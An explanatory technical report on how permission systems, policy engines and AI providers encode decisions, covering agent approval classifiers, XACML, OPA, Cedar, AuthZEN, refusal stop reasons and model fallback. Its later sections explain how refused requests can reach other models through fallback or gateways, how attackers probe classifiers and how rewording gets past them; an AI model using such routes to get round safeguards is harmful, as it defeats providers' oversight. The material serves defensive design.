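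When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries something safer. A false alarm then requires a retry instead of a person's attention. In the worked example, if the loss from blocking a harmless request fell from 5 to 1, asking a reviewer, which carries a loss of 1, would never be the best choice, even if the reviewer were always right. Sometimes the agent asks the user for permission instead. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Other companies are making similar changes. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that OpenAI's Codex combines fixed rules and a sandbox with a model that reviews approvals.

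### When a warning works

The most successful warnings in these studies were nearly always right. Browser users obeyed malware warnings, and most developers acted on PyCrypto's messages. Showing warnings rarely probably helps too, though the evidence is mostly correlational. Gorski and colleagues cite Weinberger and Felt's study of Chrome's certificate warnings and a brain-imaging experiment on warning messages by Vance and colleagues. Both teams concluded that the risk of habituation falls after a week.

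The important facts have to be in the warning itself, because users rarely open the details. Chrome users opened the additional explanation for only 1.6% of certificate warnings, and none of the Firefox users in the sample opened the technical details. PyCrypto's message gave the line of code and a replacement, so a developer could act on it immediately.

Warnings also work better when a person who does nothing stays safe. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study by Egelman and colleagues in which 60 people received fake shopping emails. Attackers would have fooled 90% of those who saw an Internet Explorer warning that didn't interrupt them, and 45% of those who saw one that did. Firefox's warning, which also interrupted people, protected everyone who saw it. In later Chrome experiments summarised by Gorski and colleagues, people's understanding of certificate warnings hardly improved,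 but many more people obeyed the warnings when the design promoted the safe choice.

For the deletion, this evidence supports a prompt that appears only when the files can't be recovered, names the directory and offers to move it to an archive instead. If nobody answers, the directory should stay where it is.

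## What happened when access-control systems returned more than permit and deny?

Designers of access-control software, which decides who may open a file or change a record, have argued for more than twenty years about how much information a decision should include. XACML, the policy language that OASIS first published in 2003, has four possible results and can attach conditions to them. Most of its successors return less information or let the policy writer choose the format. The designers of all these systems still had to decide what a program does when a rule produces an error or no rule applies.

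### Four results and two possible actions

An XACML decision point returns Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (the decision point couldn't finish its evaluation). Indeterminate can result from a network failure, a mistake in a policy, or a missing attribute, meaning a fact about the user, the file or the circumstances that the policy needs. The enforcement point has to turn all four into access or no access, and OASIS defines three kinds of enforcement point that do so differently:

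| Result | Base | Deny-biased | Permit-biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | Access | Access | Access |
| Permit, with an obligation it can't carry out | No access | No access | Access |
| Deny | No access | No access | No access |
| NotApplicable | Undefined | No access | Access |
| Indeterminate | Undefined | No access | Access |

When a decision is neither permit nor deny, a deny-biased enforcement point blocks access and a permit-biased one allows it. With a base enforcement point, the developer chooses. The standard is inconsistent, because its security advice requires enforcement points to deny access without an explicit Permit, which rules out the permit-biased kind.

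Many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission, which is risky even when every component works correctly, because the same web address can often be written in several ways. If a rule forbids access to a page but covers only one spelling of its address, a request with another spelling matches no rule and goes through. OASIS considers treating NotApplicable as permission safe only where every application is certain to use the exact syntax used in the policies. Otherwise, it recommends a catch-all Deny policy so that NotApplicable never reaches the enforcement point.

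The extra results are useful when the caller can act on them. Suppose the policy for the deletion case depends on whether a backup exists, and the application didn't supply that fact. The decision point can return Indeterminate with a status code for a missing attribute and the attribute's name. The enforcement point then looks up the backup and resubmits the request, whereas a caller that received only "deny" would have stopped there. The decision point is not allowed to name an attribute that the caller has already supplied, which prevents an endless loop. But support for status codes is optional, so a compliant product can return Indeterminate without one.

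XACML's decision point also discards some information. While it combines rules, it records whether a rule that failed to evaluate could have led to Permit, to Deny or to either. It uses this to handle errors more precisely, then reduces all three cases to plain Indeterminate before it replies.

### Permission with a condition attached

In the second row of the table, base and deny-biased enforcement points allow access only if they can carry out every obligation, because the policy's author approved the access only with those obligations attached. This rule also covers obligations the developer has never heard of, since the program can't determine whether an unfamiliar obligation is trivial or essential.

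A permit-biased enforcement point lacks this protection. Under a literal reading of the standard, it may even grant access after a Deny if it can't carry out an obligation attached to the denial, such as logging the attempt.

The committee that wrote XACML disagreed about whether it could set rules for how enforcement points used results. Polar Humenn argued in 2002 that the standard described a language, and that enforcement points could decide for themselves what to do with the result. Parducci (2002), in *7.7 Obligations*, replied that access control could hardly be reproducible if nobody could assume anything about how programs would use the results. Daniel (2002), in the same discussion, counted "permit with obligation" as a fifth outcome that any system supporting obligations had to recognise. Code that checks only for Permit treats that outcome the same as a permit without obligations.

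XACML also has "advice", which an enforcement point may safely ignore. OASIS's 2024 draft of version 4.0 keeps the four results but merges obligations and advice into a single "notice" element, with an attribute that marks which notices are obligations. This makes the format simpler, but a program that doesn't check the attribute can no longer distinguish obligations from advice.

### Open Policy Agent: any value or none

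Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine common in cloud software, lets policy writers choose what a rule returns, such as a boolean, a number, a list or a record. A policy for the deletion case could return the verdict, category and obligation together. OPA is another exception to Tallam's claim that existing engines return only a boolean.

A rule can also have no value at all. Suppose a policy protects one directory:

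```rego
deny if input.path == "/research/data"
```

If the agent asks to delete a different directory, `deny` is undefined and OPA sends a successful reply with no result in it. The integration code might handle this as follows:

```python
reply = ask_opa("agent/deny", action)
if not reply.get("result"):
    run(action)
```

This works for the ordinary cases. But the reply is also empty if the policy file never loaded, if the developer misspelled the rule's name, or, by default, if a built-in function inside the rule failed. In all three cases the agent may delete the research data. XACML has separate results for "no policy" and "evaluation failed", while here both look the same as "not denied".

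The usual remedy is to reverse the policy. Its author defines a rule called `allow` that defaults to false, and the caller runs the command only if the result is exactly true. A missing result then stops the action.

OPA's freedom has another cost. Each team can invent its own format, so integration code written for one policy may misread another.

### Cedar: skipping the broken rule

Amazon released Cedar, an open-source policy language, in 2023. It returns only Allow or Deny. The answer is Deny unless a `permit` policy matches the request, and a matching `forbid` policy overrides any number of permits. If a policy raises an error, Cedar skips it and lists the error in a separate diagnostics field. These two policies let agents delete directories except irreplaceable ones:

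```
permit (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
when { resource.irreplaceable };
```

If nobody has recorded whether a directory is irreplaceable, the second policy fails because the attribute doesn't exist. Cedar skips that policy, the first one still matches, and the answer is Allow. XACML's "deny-overrides" method of combining rules would return Indeterminate if a deny rule failed this way.

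Cedar's designers considered denying a request whenever any policy raised an error, but rejected this because one team's faulty policy could then block requests that other teams' policies permit. They also expect developers to use Cedar's validator, which checks policies against a description of the available data before deployment and catches most such mistakes. Developers who want stricter behavior can have their application read the diagnostics and refuse to act if they contain an error.

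The objection is that although skipping a broken `permit` can only remove access, skipping a broken `forbid` can grant access that the policy was written to deny. People often write `forbid` policies for the exceptions that matter most, and an application that reads only the decision can't detect that one of them failed. The validator helps if someone runs it and the data at run time matches the description, but it can't rule out some errors, such as a calculation that produces too large a number.

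An author can avoid the problem by making missing information count against the request:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"delete", resource)
unless { resource has replaceable && resource.replaceable };
```

This version blocks the deletion unless someone has recorded that the directory is replaceable. It depends on a careful policy author, but it protects applications whose developers never look at the diagnostics.

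People who write XACML policies can create the same gap. For each attribute, they choose whether a missing value leads to Indeterminate or counts as an empty set. If it counts as an empty set, a rule that denies access to credit risks doesn't match a customer whose credit status is unknown. OASIS warns that the system could then grant access if the server holding the credit data is down, or if customers can use privacy settings to hide their status.

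### Kubernetes: a setting for failure

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, lets administrators choose what happens when a check on a request can't be completed. Before creating or changing something, Kubernetes can send the request to an outside checking service, called an admission webhook. If the service is unreachable, takes too long or returns an error, the webhook's `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens next. `Fail` rejects the request, and `Ignore` lets it continue.

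The test version of this interface used `Ignore` by default. The stable version, released in 2019, switched the default to `Fail`. But if the checking service runs inside the cluster it protects and goes down, `Fail` can stop Kubernetes from starting a new copy, because that request may need approval from the same unreachable service. Administrators avoid this by exempting the service from its own checks.

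Kubernetes later added policies that it evaluates without an outside service. Whoever applies such a policy chooses what happens when a request violates it: `Deny` rejects the request, `Warn` sends the user a message, and `Audit` adds the violation to the audit log. An administrator can start a new rule with `Warn` and `Audit`, see how many legitimate requests it would have stopped, and then switch to `Deny`.

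A policy set to `Fail` and `Warn` produces only a warning when the policy itself fails, because the action for violations also applies to failures. This interaction is easy to miss, but both settings are in configuration that a reviewer can read. In the deletion case, the equivalent choice was an exception handler inside a helper function.

### AuthZEN: a boolean and optional context

OPA, Cedar and XACML return decisions in different formats, so an application written for one engine can't easily move to another. AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation working group, set out to give them a common interface. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a reply with one required field, `decision`, which is true or false. An optional field, `context`, can hold anything else, including reasons, obligations and instructions to log in again with a stronger method.

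The foundation's members approved the final specification in January 2026 by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (Jordan, 2026, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*). Later versions may add to the interface but not modify it, so the boolean will stay.

In its charter for a subgroup on obligations, AuthZEN had considered whether replies should include XACML's other two results or keep true and false and put the rest in an attached object. The group also worried that obligations would require the enforcement point to make decisions, which is the decision point's job. According to AuthZEN's minutes (2024), a participant in an April 2024 meeting preferred advice to obligations because many applications already used something like advice for stronger logins, while obligations would "introduce a new burden".

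A boolean has the advantage that any product can produce one and any developer can act on one. Logius' *Dutch government profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API* adapts the interface for the Dutch government's own systems. *Not every authorization decision is allow or deny*, by the authorization software vendor Cerbos, adds that a plain boolean keeps audit records clear, because no accompanying value can soften a recorded denial. Cerbos accepts that the enforcement point must then read the accompanying data as well as the boolean, which careless integration code fails to do.

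Optional context is fairly safe for softening a denial but unsafe for putting conditions on a permission, because callers can ignore it. If the decision is false and the context includes a note that a person could approve the deletion, a caller that ignores the note blocks an action that might have been fine. If the decision is true and the context includes a requirement to remove customers' names first, a caller that ignores the requirement sends the names.

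Under the specification, a caller that doesn't understand the context of a true decision "MAY" reject the decision, so the caller may also act on it. Another rule requires receivers to ignore unknown fields. This lets old software work with new services, but an obligation only works if receivers don't ignore it.

The service handles errors more strictly. If one item in a batch of requests fails, its decision defaults to false, and the context can include the reason. In one example, the decision is false both for a document that doesn't exist and for one the user may not edit, and only the context distinguishes them. If the whole request fails, the service returns an HTTP error instead of a decision. An ordinary denial is a successful reply containing false, so code that checks only whether the call succeeded would allow every denied action.

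*XACML 3.0 Profile of OpenID AuthZEN 1.0*, a draft for connecting the two standards, converts Permit to true and the other three results to false, unless an administrator decides that NotApplicable should also count as true. The draft has a heading for obligations and advice but no rules under it. A "permit with obligation" would therefore become true, and each product's developers would have to work out how to pass on the obligation.

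### Can an optional field carry a duty?

AuthZEN's members took up this problem in March 2026. Babeanu (2026) proposed in *Obligations and Advices* that an enforcement point must change the decision to false if it can't carry out an obligation or the attempt fails. For example, if the decision is true with an obligation to check the user's identity again, a user who fails that check gets no access.

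Gazitt (2026), in *Obligations and Advices*, wanted obligations to be an optional add-on, with the decision point and the enforcement point declaring beforehand what they support. Otherwise, a decision point might send an obligation to an enforcement point built before obligations existed. Gazitt asked whether the decision point should then always answer false or leave the obligation out. Babeanu replied that there was nothing to negotiate, because an enforcement point must deny whatever it doesn't understand.

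Babeanu's rule is simpler and matches XACML's, but software will follow it only if its developers know about it. An enforcement point that follows version 1.0 may read `true`, ignore the rest of the response and still comply with the specification. The safe answer to Gazitt's question is therefore to return `false` to any caller that hasn't declared support for the obligation.

The group has since drafted an add-on that combines elements of both. According to the OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group* page, the draft requires an enforcement point to perform every action attached to a decision in order to honour it. The draft also includes a way for the two sides to establish which obligations they both support.

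Another draft adds a way to express "ask". When a decision point denies a request that someone could approve, it can mark the denial as "requestable". The application then submits a request for approval and, after a person approves it, queries the decision point again. The denial stands until the second response arrives. An application that doesn't support requestable denials receives only false, so in the deletion case the directory would not be deleted. A third draft translates MCP messages into AuthZEN requests, so the same boolean would control AI agents' access to their tools.

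### New vocabularies for AI agents

Proposals for AI agents in 2026 went the other way and added verdicts. The most detailed is Tallam's, with six "interruption primitives" that the decision point can return at any of seven stages of an agent's work, from forming a plan to recording the result:

| Verdict | What it does | In the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the agent until a condition resolves | Hold the command while a second check runs |
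| Escalate | Sends the decision to a person or another authority | Ask the project's owner |
| Narrow | Lets the agent continue with fewer permissions | Allow deletion only inside the temporary folder |
| Modify | Rewrites the action | Move the files to an archive |
| Defer | Waits for a condition and reconsiders at a deadline | Delete once the backup has finished |
| Rollback | Returns to an earlier state and undoes the effects | Restore the directory |

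Tallam treats ordinary access control as a special case in which "deny" is a pause that never ends. The vocabulary clearly helps here because four of the six verdicts could let the agent finish tidying the project without asking anyone. Tallam argues that the six cover every intervention agents need, but acknowledges that the argument isn't a formal proof.

Some of the definitions would be easy to get wrong. A deferred action goes back for another decision if its deadline passes. A pause can also have a time limit, but when it expires, the agent resumes from where it stopped. The definition doesn't specify whether anything checks the action again first. A developer who confused the two, or read the definition of a pause literally, could build a check that fails open when it times out.

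Tallam built the decision-making core and tested it on a simulated agent with simulated enforcement points. Average decision times ranged from about 5 to 15 microseconds, so returning more than permit or deny need not slow an agent down. The core correctly calculated the final agent's permissions in all 5,000 randomly generated chains of agents delegating work to one another. When the simulated agent read confidential data and then tried to send a message outside the organisation, the core returned "narrow".

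These results concern how verdicts are produced. They don't show whether real software would enforce them, and Tallam reports no test with a live agent. Most of the difficulty is in enforcement. Few agent frameworks let outside software inspect a plan before the agent acts on it. Rollback requires a way to undo each action, but a sent email can't be undone, and a directory can be restored only from a copy. Tallam acknowledges that escalation is also subject to the approval fatigue described earlier.

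Other proposals have less evidence behind them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, one of the designs described earlier that pair a verdict with obligations, also has a second list of actions for when confidence is low: proceed, proceed with a warning, retry, use a fallback, escalate or terminate. The paper describes itself as a research proposal and does not claim better benchmark results.

The proposals also define their verdicts differently. Tallam's "defer" means waiting for a condition, while Claude Code's means waiting for an answer from the surrounding program, so a wrapper that matched verdicts by name would confuse the two.

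Adding verdicts also creates more ways for careless code to mishandle them. The first `is_safe` function from the deletion case, which tests `!= "deny"`, would treat all six of Tallam's verdicts as permission to delete the directory. The second, which tests `== "allow"`, would treat all six as a block. Blocking is safer, but the agent would still have no more options than a boolean gives it, unless the interface forces its caller to handle each verdict separately.

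## What do AI services return when they decline a request, and what do applications do with it?

AI services differ in how they report that a model or filter has declined a request. Some return an error, and others return a successful reply with no text. Sometimes the only sign is a polite refusal in the model's reply. An application written to detect one of these forms can miss the others.

### Three forms of refusal from one provider

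Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms for its Claude models alone:

| Form | What the application receives | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier refusal | HTTP status 200, with the stop reason "refusal" | A safety classifier detects a policy violation |
| Validation error | HTTP status 400 | The input fails a validation or copyright check |
| The model's own refusal | Ordinary text | The model itself declines |

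Status 200 is the web's code for success, and 400 means that the server rejected the request as faulty.

Suppose a security team uses an application that summarises reports about malware, and the classifier on Claude Fable 5 mistakes one report for a request to write malware. The application gets a successful reply with these main fields, shown here in simplified form:

```
content                    (empty)
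stop_reason                refusal
stop_details.category      cyber
stop_details.explanation   (a sentence for people to read)
```

Monitoring that counts errors misses this reply. In a batch, where the application submits many requests together, Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded". If the team summarises 500 reports overnight, its dashboard could show 500 successes even though some summaries are missing.

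The category takes one of five values, apart from the permanently empty case described earlier:

| Category | What the classifier suspects | Charge if the refusal comes before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or exploit development | No |
| `bio` | Dangerous biological methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | An attempt to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
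| `general_harms` | Another breach of the usage policy | No |

These categories call for different responses. A `reasoning_extraction` refusal is usually caused by the developer's own prompt, for example one that asks for a "reasoning" field in the output, and the developer can fix it by changing the prompt. A developer who gets a `cyber` refusal for legitimate defensive work may have reason to apply to Anthropic's verification programme for security professionals.

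Anthropic's sample code for streamed replies reads only the stop reason. When it finds a refusal, it deletes the conversation and prints a message saying so. A security engineer and a developer with a badly worded prompt would both lose their conversations without learning why.

The user may not have written the text that caused the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. In the malware example, the engineer's request was harmless and the attached report set off the classifier.

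The model's own refusals are the hardest to detect because the application can identify them only by their wording. However, Anthropic's guides are inconsistent on this point. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that these refusals also carry the stop reason "refusal", so a developer should be ready for refusals with or without it.

### What four other companies return

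Developers often start from the sample code in a provider's documentation, so the table compares the samples in OpenAI's *Moderation*, Microsoft's *QuickStart* and two Google guides. It also includes the response format from AWS's *ApplyGuardrail*, a reference page without sample application code.

| Interface | Field that the example reads | What that field omits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | `flagged` | Category, scores, and whether text or an image caused the flag |
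| Google's Gemini API | `output_text` | The error code that explains a block |
| Google Cloud's Gemini API | Text, finish reason and all ratings | Little, provided that the filters are on |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Severity for each category | Matches with the developer's own list of forbidden terms |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No example; `action` is the main result | Reason, category, confidence and how much text the guardrail checked |

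OpenAI's moderation service classifies text and images. It returns one `flagged` value, plus a true-or-false result and a score for each of 13 categories. Developers can request these results together with a generated reply. The example of such a request is given in five programming languages, and four of the versions print only `flagged`. NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a guide for NeMo Guardrails users, also enables the version that uses `flagged` and leaves the category checks commented out.

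In OpenAI's sample result, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and `flagged` is true. A film archive would probably accept the frame and a children's site would probably reject it, but both receive the same flag. OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals for the application's own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision". A model's refusal that discusses the harmful subject can also trigger the flag, so an application that hides every flagged reply may hide a helpful refusal.

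The flag is also more reliable for some harms than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy on text as the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores pick out violations without false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 1, and the model scored 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment.

Using `flagged` still has the advantage of leaving threshold adjustments to OpenAI. OpenAI continually upgrades the model behind the service and warns that developers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. But OpenAI doesn't provide the thresholds behind the flag, as a participant in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* complained.

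Google returns the same kind of block in two ways. The newer Gemini interface returns an HTTP 400 error with a code such as `safety`. The code doesn't identify the category of harm or whether the filter blocked the prompt or the reply. For a blocked reply, Google's cloud platform returns an ordinary response that has no text but includes the finish reason `SAFETY` and probability and severity ratings for each category. The platform's Python example prints all of this, which makes it the most complete of the examples compared here.

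But the adjustable filters are off by default for recent models on both services, and Google's cloud platform returns no ratings when the filters are off. An application that takes missing ratings to mean the content is safe would then approve everything. A separate setting returns ratings without blocking anything, but Google restricts who can use it.

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's severity-rating service, rates text in each of four categories and leaves the verdict to the developer. Microsoft's example in the C# language looks up each level like this, in shortened form:

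```csharp
results.FirstOrDefault(a => a.Category == TextCategory.Hate)?.Severity ?? 0
```

The `?? 0` at the end supplies a zero if the hate speech result is missing, and zero is also the level for safe text. A result could be missing because the developer asked for only some of the categories. The service can also stop its analysis as soon as a text matches the developer's list of forbidden terms. If it then returns no severity levels, this code would print four zeros for a text that contains a banned term. The Python example in the same guide is safer because it would crash if a category were missing.

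Microsoft tells developers that Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, signals filtered content with either an error or a successful reply whose finish reason is `content_filter`. In the GitHub discussion *Should Content property ever come back null with FinishReason=ChatFilter*, a developer who had received an empty reply and no error was told that when the prompt is acceptable but the reply is filtered, the service returns status 200, the HTTP code for success.

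A filtered prompt produces an error, but the reason for the block can be hard to find in it. EverWorker's *KB002*, a support article from a company that sells AI agents, reproduces one such error. The main message says only that the prompt triggered a content policy and suggests changing the prompt. A nested field shows that the filter rated the prompt safe in the hate speech category but detected a jailbreak, an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. If an application logs only the main message, its developers can't tell an attack from an unlucky choice of words.

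Amazon Bedrock Guardrails returns an `action` of either `NONE` or `GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED`. An intervention might mean that the guardrail blocked the text or that it removed sensitive details and returned a usable version. `NONE` is also ambiguous because a filter can detect a violation without blocking anything, and according to AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter*, it reports the two separately. The response also gives the number of characters checked and the total number. If the guardrail checked 1,000 of 5,000 characters, `NONE` applies only to those 1,000.

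### Retrying on a less capable model

An application can send a refused or failed request to another model or service, which is called fallback. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested doing this manually to developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could try the older Sonnet 4, which had different restrictions. By June 2026, Anthropic's programming interface could do this automatically, though only from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8.

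Anthropic now chooses the fallback model by the category of the flagged request. It sets stricter safeguards on more capable models, so an older model may be allowed to answer a request that a newer one must refuse. In its own apps, a flagged cybersecurity request to Opus 5.5 goes to Opus 4.8, while a flagged biology request goes to Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no recommended fallback, so they stay refused. Developers can also name up to three fallback models.

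The apps switch models by default, show a notice and label the reply with the model that wrote it. Applications built on the programming interface must request fallback and display any notice themselves. If the security team's application does request it, the reply to the malware report might look like this in simplified form:

```
model         Claude Opus 4.8
content       1. fallback block
                   handover:  Fable 5 -> Opus 4.8
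                   trigger:   refusal (cyber)
              2. text block
                   "The report describes..."
stop_reason   end_turn
```

The stop reason is now `end_turn`, the value for a normal reply, so code that checks only for the stop reason "refusal" would miss that a safeguard had acted. The evidence is in the `fallback` block and in `usage.iterations`, a separate list of attempts that names every model that ran.

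Later replies in the same conversation may lack the block. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic tries to send the conversation straight to the fallback model, which avoids repeating a predictable refusal. No model declines those later requests, so only the list of attempts and the model's name show that the fallback model is still answering.

In June, the `fallback` block that Bricken and colleagues described had no category, and streamed replies did not show when a refusal had come before any output. The current version adds the category and marks such a refusal by putting the block at the start of the stream.

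When fallback fails, it can look as if the safety checks have become stricter. If the second model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal with the name of a model to try directly, so an application may see more refusals during busy periods even though the classifier hasn't changed. Developers must also configure fallback separately for retry buttons, background jobs and any agents that another agent starts. Batches don't support automatic fallback, so the team's overnight job would need to collect its refused reports and resend them.

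### One refusal in two applications

A naive version of the team's application asks for a summary, joins whatever text comes back and saves it:

```python
reply = client.messages.create(
    model="claude-fable-5", max_tokens=1024, messages=question)
summary = "".join(b.text for b in reply.content if b.type == "text")
save(report_id, summary)
```

When the classifier declines the report, `content` is empty, so the application saves an empty summary without crashing. An engineer who opens the record may conclude that the report contained nothing important. If the classifier stops the model partway through, the application saves an incomplete summary, although Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after a refusal.

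Another common way to read the reply, `reply.content[0].text`, would crash on the empty list. A crash is easier to notice, unless an error handler catches it and resends the same request, which the same model will usually refuse again.

With fallback turned on, the naive application gets a real summary, but the application still reads only the text, so it loses the refusal, the refusal's category and the name of the model that wrote the summary. If the team compares the quality of different models, it will credit Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8. If a summary is unusually weak, nobody will know that a less capable model wrote it.

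A more careful version keeps this information:

```python
reply = client.beta.messages.create(
    model="claude-fable-5", max_tokens=1024, messages=question,
    fallbacks="default", betas=["server-side-fallback-2026-07-01"])

for block in reply.content:
    if block.type == "fallback":
        log_refusal(report_id, block.trigger.category)

if reply.stop_reason == "refusal":
    log_refusal(report_id, reply.stop_details.category)
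    send_to_person(report_id)
elif reply.stop_reason == "end_turn":
    save(report_id, text_of(reply), written_by=reply.model)
else:
    mark_incomplete(report_id)
```

If Opus 4.8 answers, the application saves the summary under the right name and logs the `cyber` refusal. If no model answers, a person gets the report. The last branch handles replies that stopped for other reasons, such as reaching the length limit. An application with longer conversations would also need to read `usage.iterations`, because later replies may have no `fallback` block.

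The careful version still fails in one case: if the model declines in ordinary text, the application saves "I can't help with that" as the summary. The developer could reduce this risk by rejecting replies that lack required fields, such as the malware's name and the affected systems.

### Gateways that try another provider

Many applications reach models through a gateway, a service that connects to several providers and converts their replies into one format. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes an open-source gateway with separate lists of backup models for policy refusals, prompts that are too long and all other errors. In one example, a request that breaks Azure OpenAI's content policy goes to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The gateway's operator configures this, so the application's developers may not know about it.

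An operator can also reroute refused requests by accident. A LiteLLM (2024) update extended the gateway's default fallbacks, which are meant to keep an application running when a model fails, to cover policy refusals. Someone who adds a default fallback to handle outages may not realise that it also applies to refusals.

In some cases, the LiteLLM gateway recognises a refusal by checking the provider's error message for particular phrases. If the provider rewords the message, the gateway may treat the refusal as an ordinary fault and use a different fallback list. An operator can also write a rule that counts a reply as a failure when its wording resembles a refusal. This catches refusals in ordinary text, but it can also flag a reply that only quotes one.

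LiteLLM's logs record how many fallbacks a request needed and which model the application originally asked for. Neither entry gives the cause, so a fallback triggered by an outage looks the same in these entries as one triggered by a safety filter. Anthropic's `fallback` block does record the cause.

Some gateways let the operator decide how much of a safety result to pass on. WSO2's gateway, which can apply Amazon's guardrail, has one setting that shows the caller the detailed assessment and another that lets requests through when the guardrail fails. The sample configuration enables only the first.

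### Charging for refusals

An attacker can also learn from refusals by sending many versions of a harmful request and seeing which ones the classifier misses. In June 2026, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that its classifiers refused before the model produced any output, so those failed attempts were free.

Anthropic now charges for refusals that come before any output in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It chose these categories because they had few false alarms as of September 2026. Refusals before any output are still free in the `cyber` and `general_harms` categories. A biologist whose harmless request triggers the `bio` classifier therefore pays for the mistake, unlike a security team wrongly refused under `cyber` before any output.

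The charge covers only the text of the request, so a short attempt costs little. The charge probably matters most to people who send very many requests. Anthropic gives no figures for how much probing it prevents.

When a developer retries a refused request on a second model, that model has to process the conversation again because it can't use the processed copy that providers store to continue long conversations cheaply. Anthropic refunds most of the extra cost through a "fallback credit". According to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, a developer on Amazon's platform must use the credit within five minutes and can't change the request, except to add the partial reply. A developer who rewords a refused request to get past the classifier therefore doesn't qualify.

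### Rescued requests and hidden refusals

Fallback is meant to compensate for the classifiers' mistakes. Bricken and colleagues describe Fable 5's safeguards as deliberately conservative and acknowledge that they sometimes stop harmless technical work. Sending that work to Opus 4.8 lets the user finish it, and the risk is limited because Opus 4.8 is less capable and has its own safeguards.

The argument against sending declined requests to another model is that each extra model gives a harmful request another chance to be answered. Suppose every model declines 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and that the models make their mistakes independently. Adding a second model reduces the share of harmless requests that get no answer from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the share of harmful requests that get an answer from 10% to 19%.

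Which effect matters more depends on the traffic. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are harmful and $M$ the loss when the second model answers one. With the earlier loss of 5 for blocking a harmless request, the second model reduces the total loss if:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times M p \;<\; 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 5\,(1-p)$$

If $M$ is 100, as in the earlier example, fallback is worthwhile only when fewer than about 2.6% of requests are harmful. If the second model is weak enough to reduce $M$ to 20, the limit rises to about 11.7%. This supports Anthropic's choice of less capable fallback models. A gateway that resends refused requests to an equally capable model from another company doesn't get this higher limit. Real models probably make similar mistakes to one another, which would reduce both the gain and the harm from fallback.

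Fallback also makes misuse harder to see. If a user's requests trigger 50 refusals in an hour and a second model answers them all, an application that reads only the text gets 50 normal replies. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and successful fallbacks, and to raise an alarm when the two numbers diverge. That alarm detects requests that no model answered, but it would miss this user because both numbers rise together. A security team would also need to monitor the number of refusals on its own.

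Anthropic can see the whole sequence when both models are its own, but when a gateway moves the request to another company, the first provider sees only the refusal and the second sees what looks like a new request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI models while they are in use and found commercial technology in place for 15. That readiness depended on the cooperation of the deployer, the organisation that runs the application. A provider can't stop a deployer from sending a refused request to another company's model.

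Sending a refused request to another company doesn't always evade a safety measure. Anthropic uses its `frontier_llm` category to enforce commercial terms against helping competitors, and the classifier sometimes catches harmless machine-learning work. A developer might reasonably resend those requests elsewhere while leaving `bio` refusals in place, but can separate the two only if the application or gateway has kept the category.

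## What is lost when frameworks and wrappers translate safety results?

Developers who want to use models from several companies often install a wrapper instead of writing separate code for each company. OpenRouter's *API Reference* says that developers who use its gateway need to learn only one format. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, supports more than 20 providers, according to the institute.

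A wrapper needs a table that maps all these providers' values to one format. Providers report safety results differently, so whoever writes the table has to merge some values and guess at others.

### Five values for every provider

The stop reason, which many libraries call the finish reason, records why a model stopped writing. Many wrappers use OpenAI's five values. `stop` means the reply ended naturally, and `length` means it reached the size limit. `tool_calls` and the older `function_call` mean the model called a tool. `content_filter` means OpenAI's filters removed content.

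A wrapper might translate several of Google's values as `content_filter`. `SAFETY` comes from a filter that developers can adjust. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, usually for child sexual abuse material, and `SPII`, for sensitive personal information, come from filters they can't adjust. `RECITATION` means the model may have been reciting existing text. If a wrapper merges all four, a developer can't tell whether changing a setting would help, and an operator can't distinguish a user who asked for abuse material from one who asked for song lyrics.

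The table also needs a rule for values that don't exist yet. Suppose a developer wrote this translation for Anthropic's models in early 2025:

```python
def translate(reason):
    if reason == "max_tokens": return "length"
    if reason == "tool_use":   return "tool_calls"
    return "stop"
```

The last line was correct for every other value at the time. When Anthropic introduced the stop reason `refusal` with its Claude 4 models, the function would have started reporting refusals as normal replies. Returning a separate value for anything unfamiliar is a safer default. Docs.rs' *llmsdk-xai 0.1.1*, a small library for xAI's models, returns `Other` for unfamiliar values and keeps the provider's original text in a second field.

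### The same refusal in different libraries

If Claude's classifier declines the malware report from the earlier example, Inspect changes the stop reason to `content_filter` but, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, keeps Anthropic's category and explanation in `stop_details`. LiteLLM's gateway also returns `content_filter`. According to LiteLLM's *Output*, the gateway stores the provider's own value in `native_finish_reason` whenever the two differ. OpenRouter has had a field with the same name since it announced *Standardized finish reasons* in January 2025.

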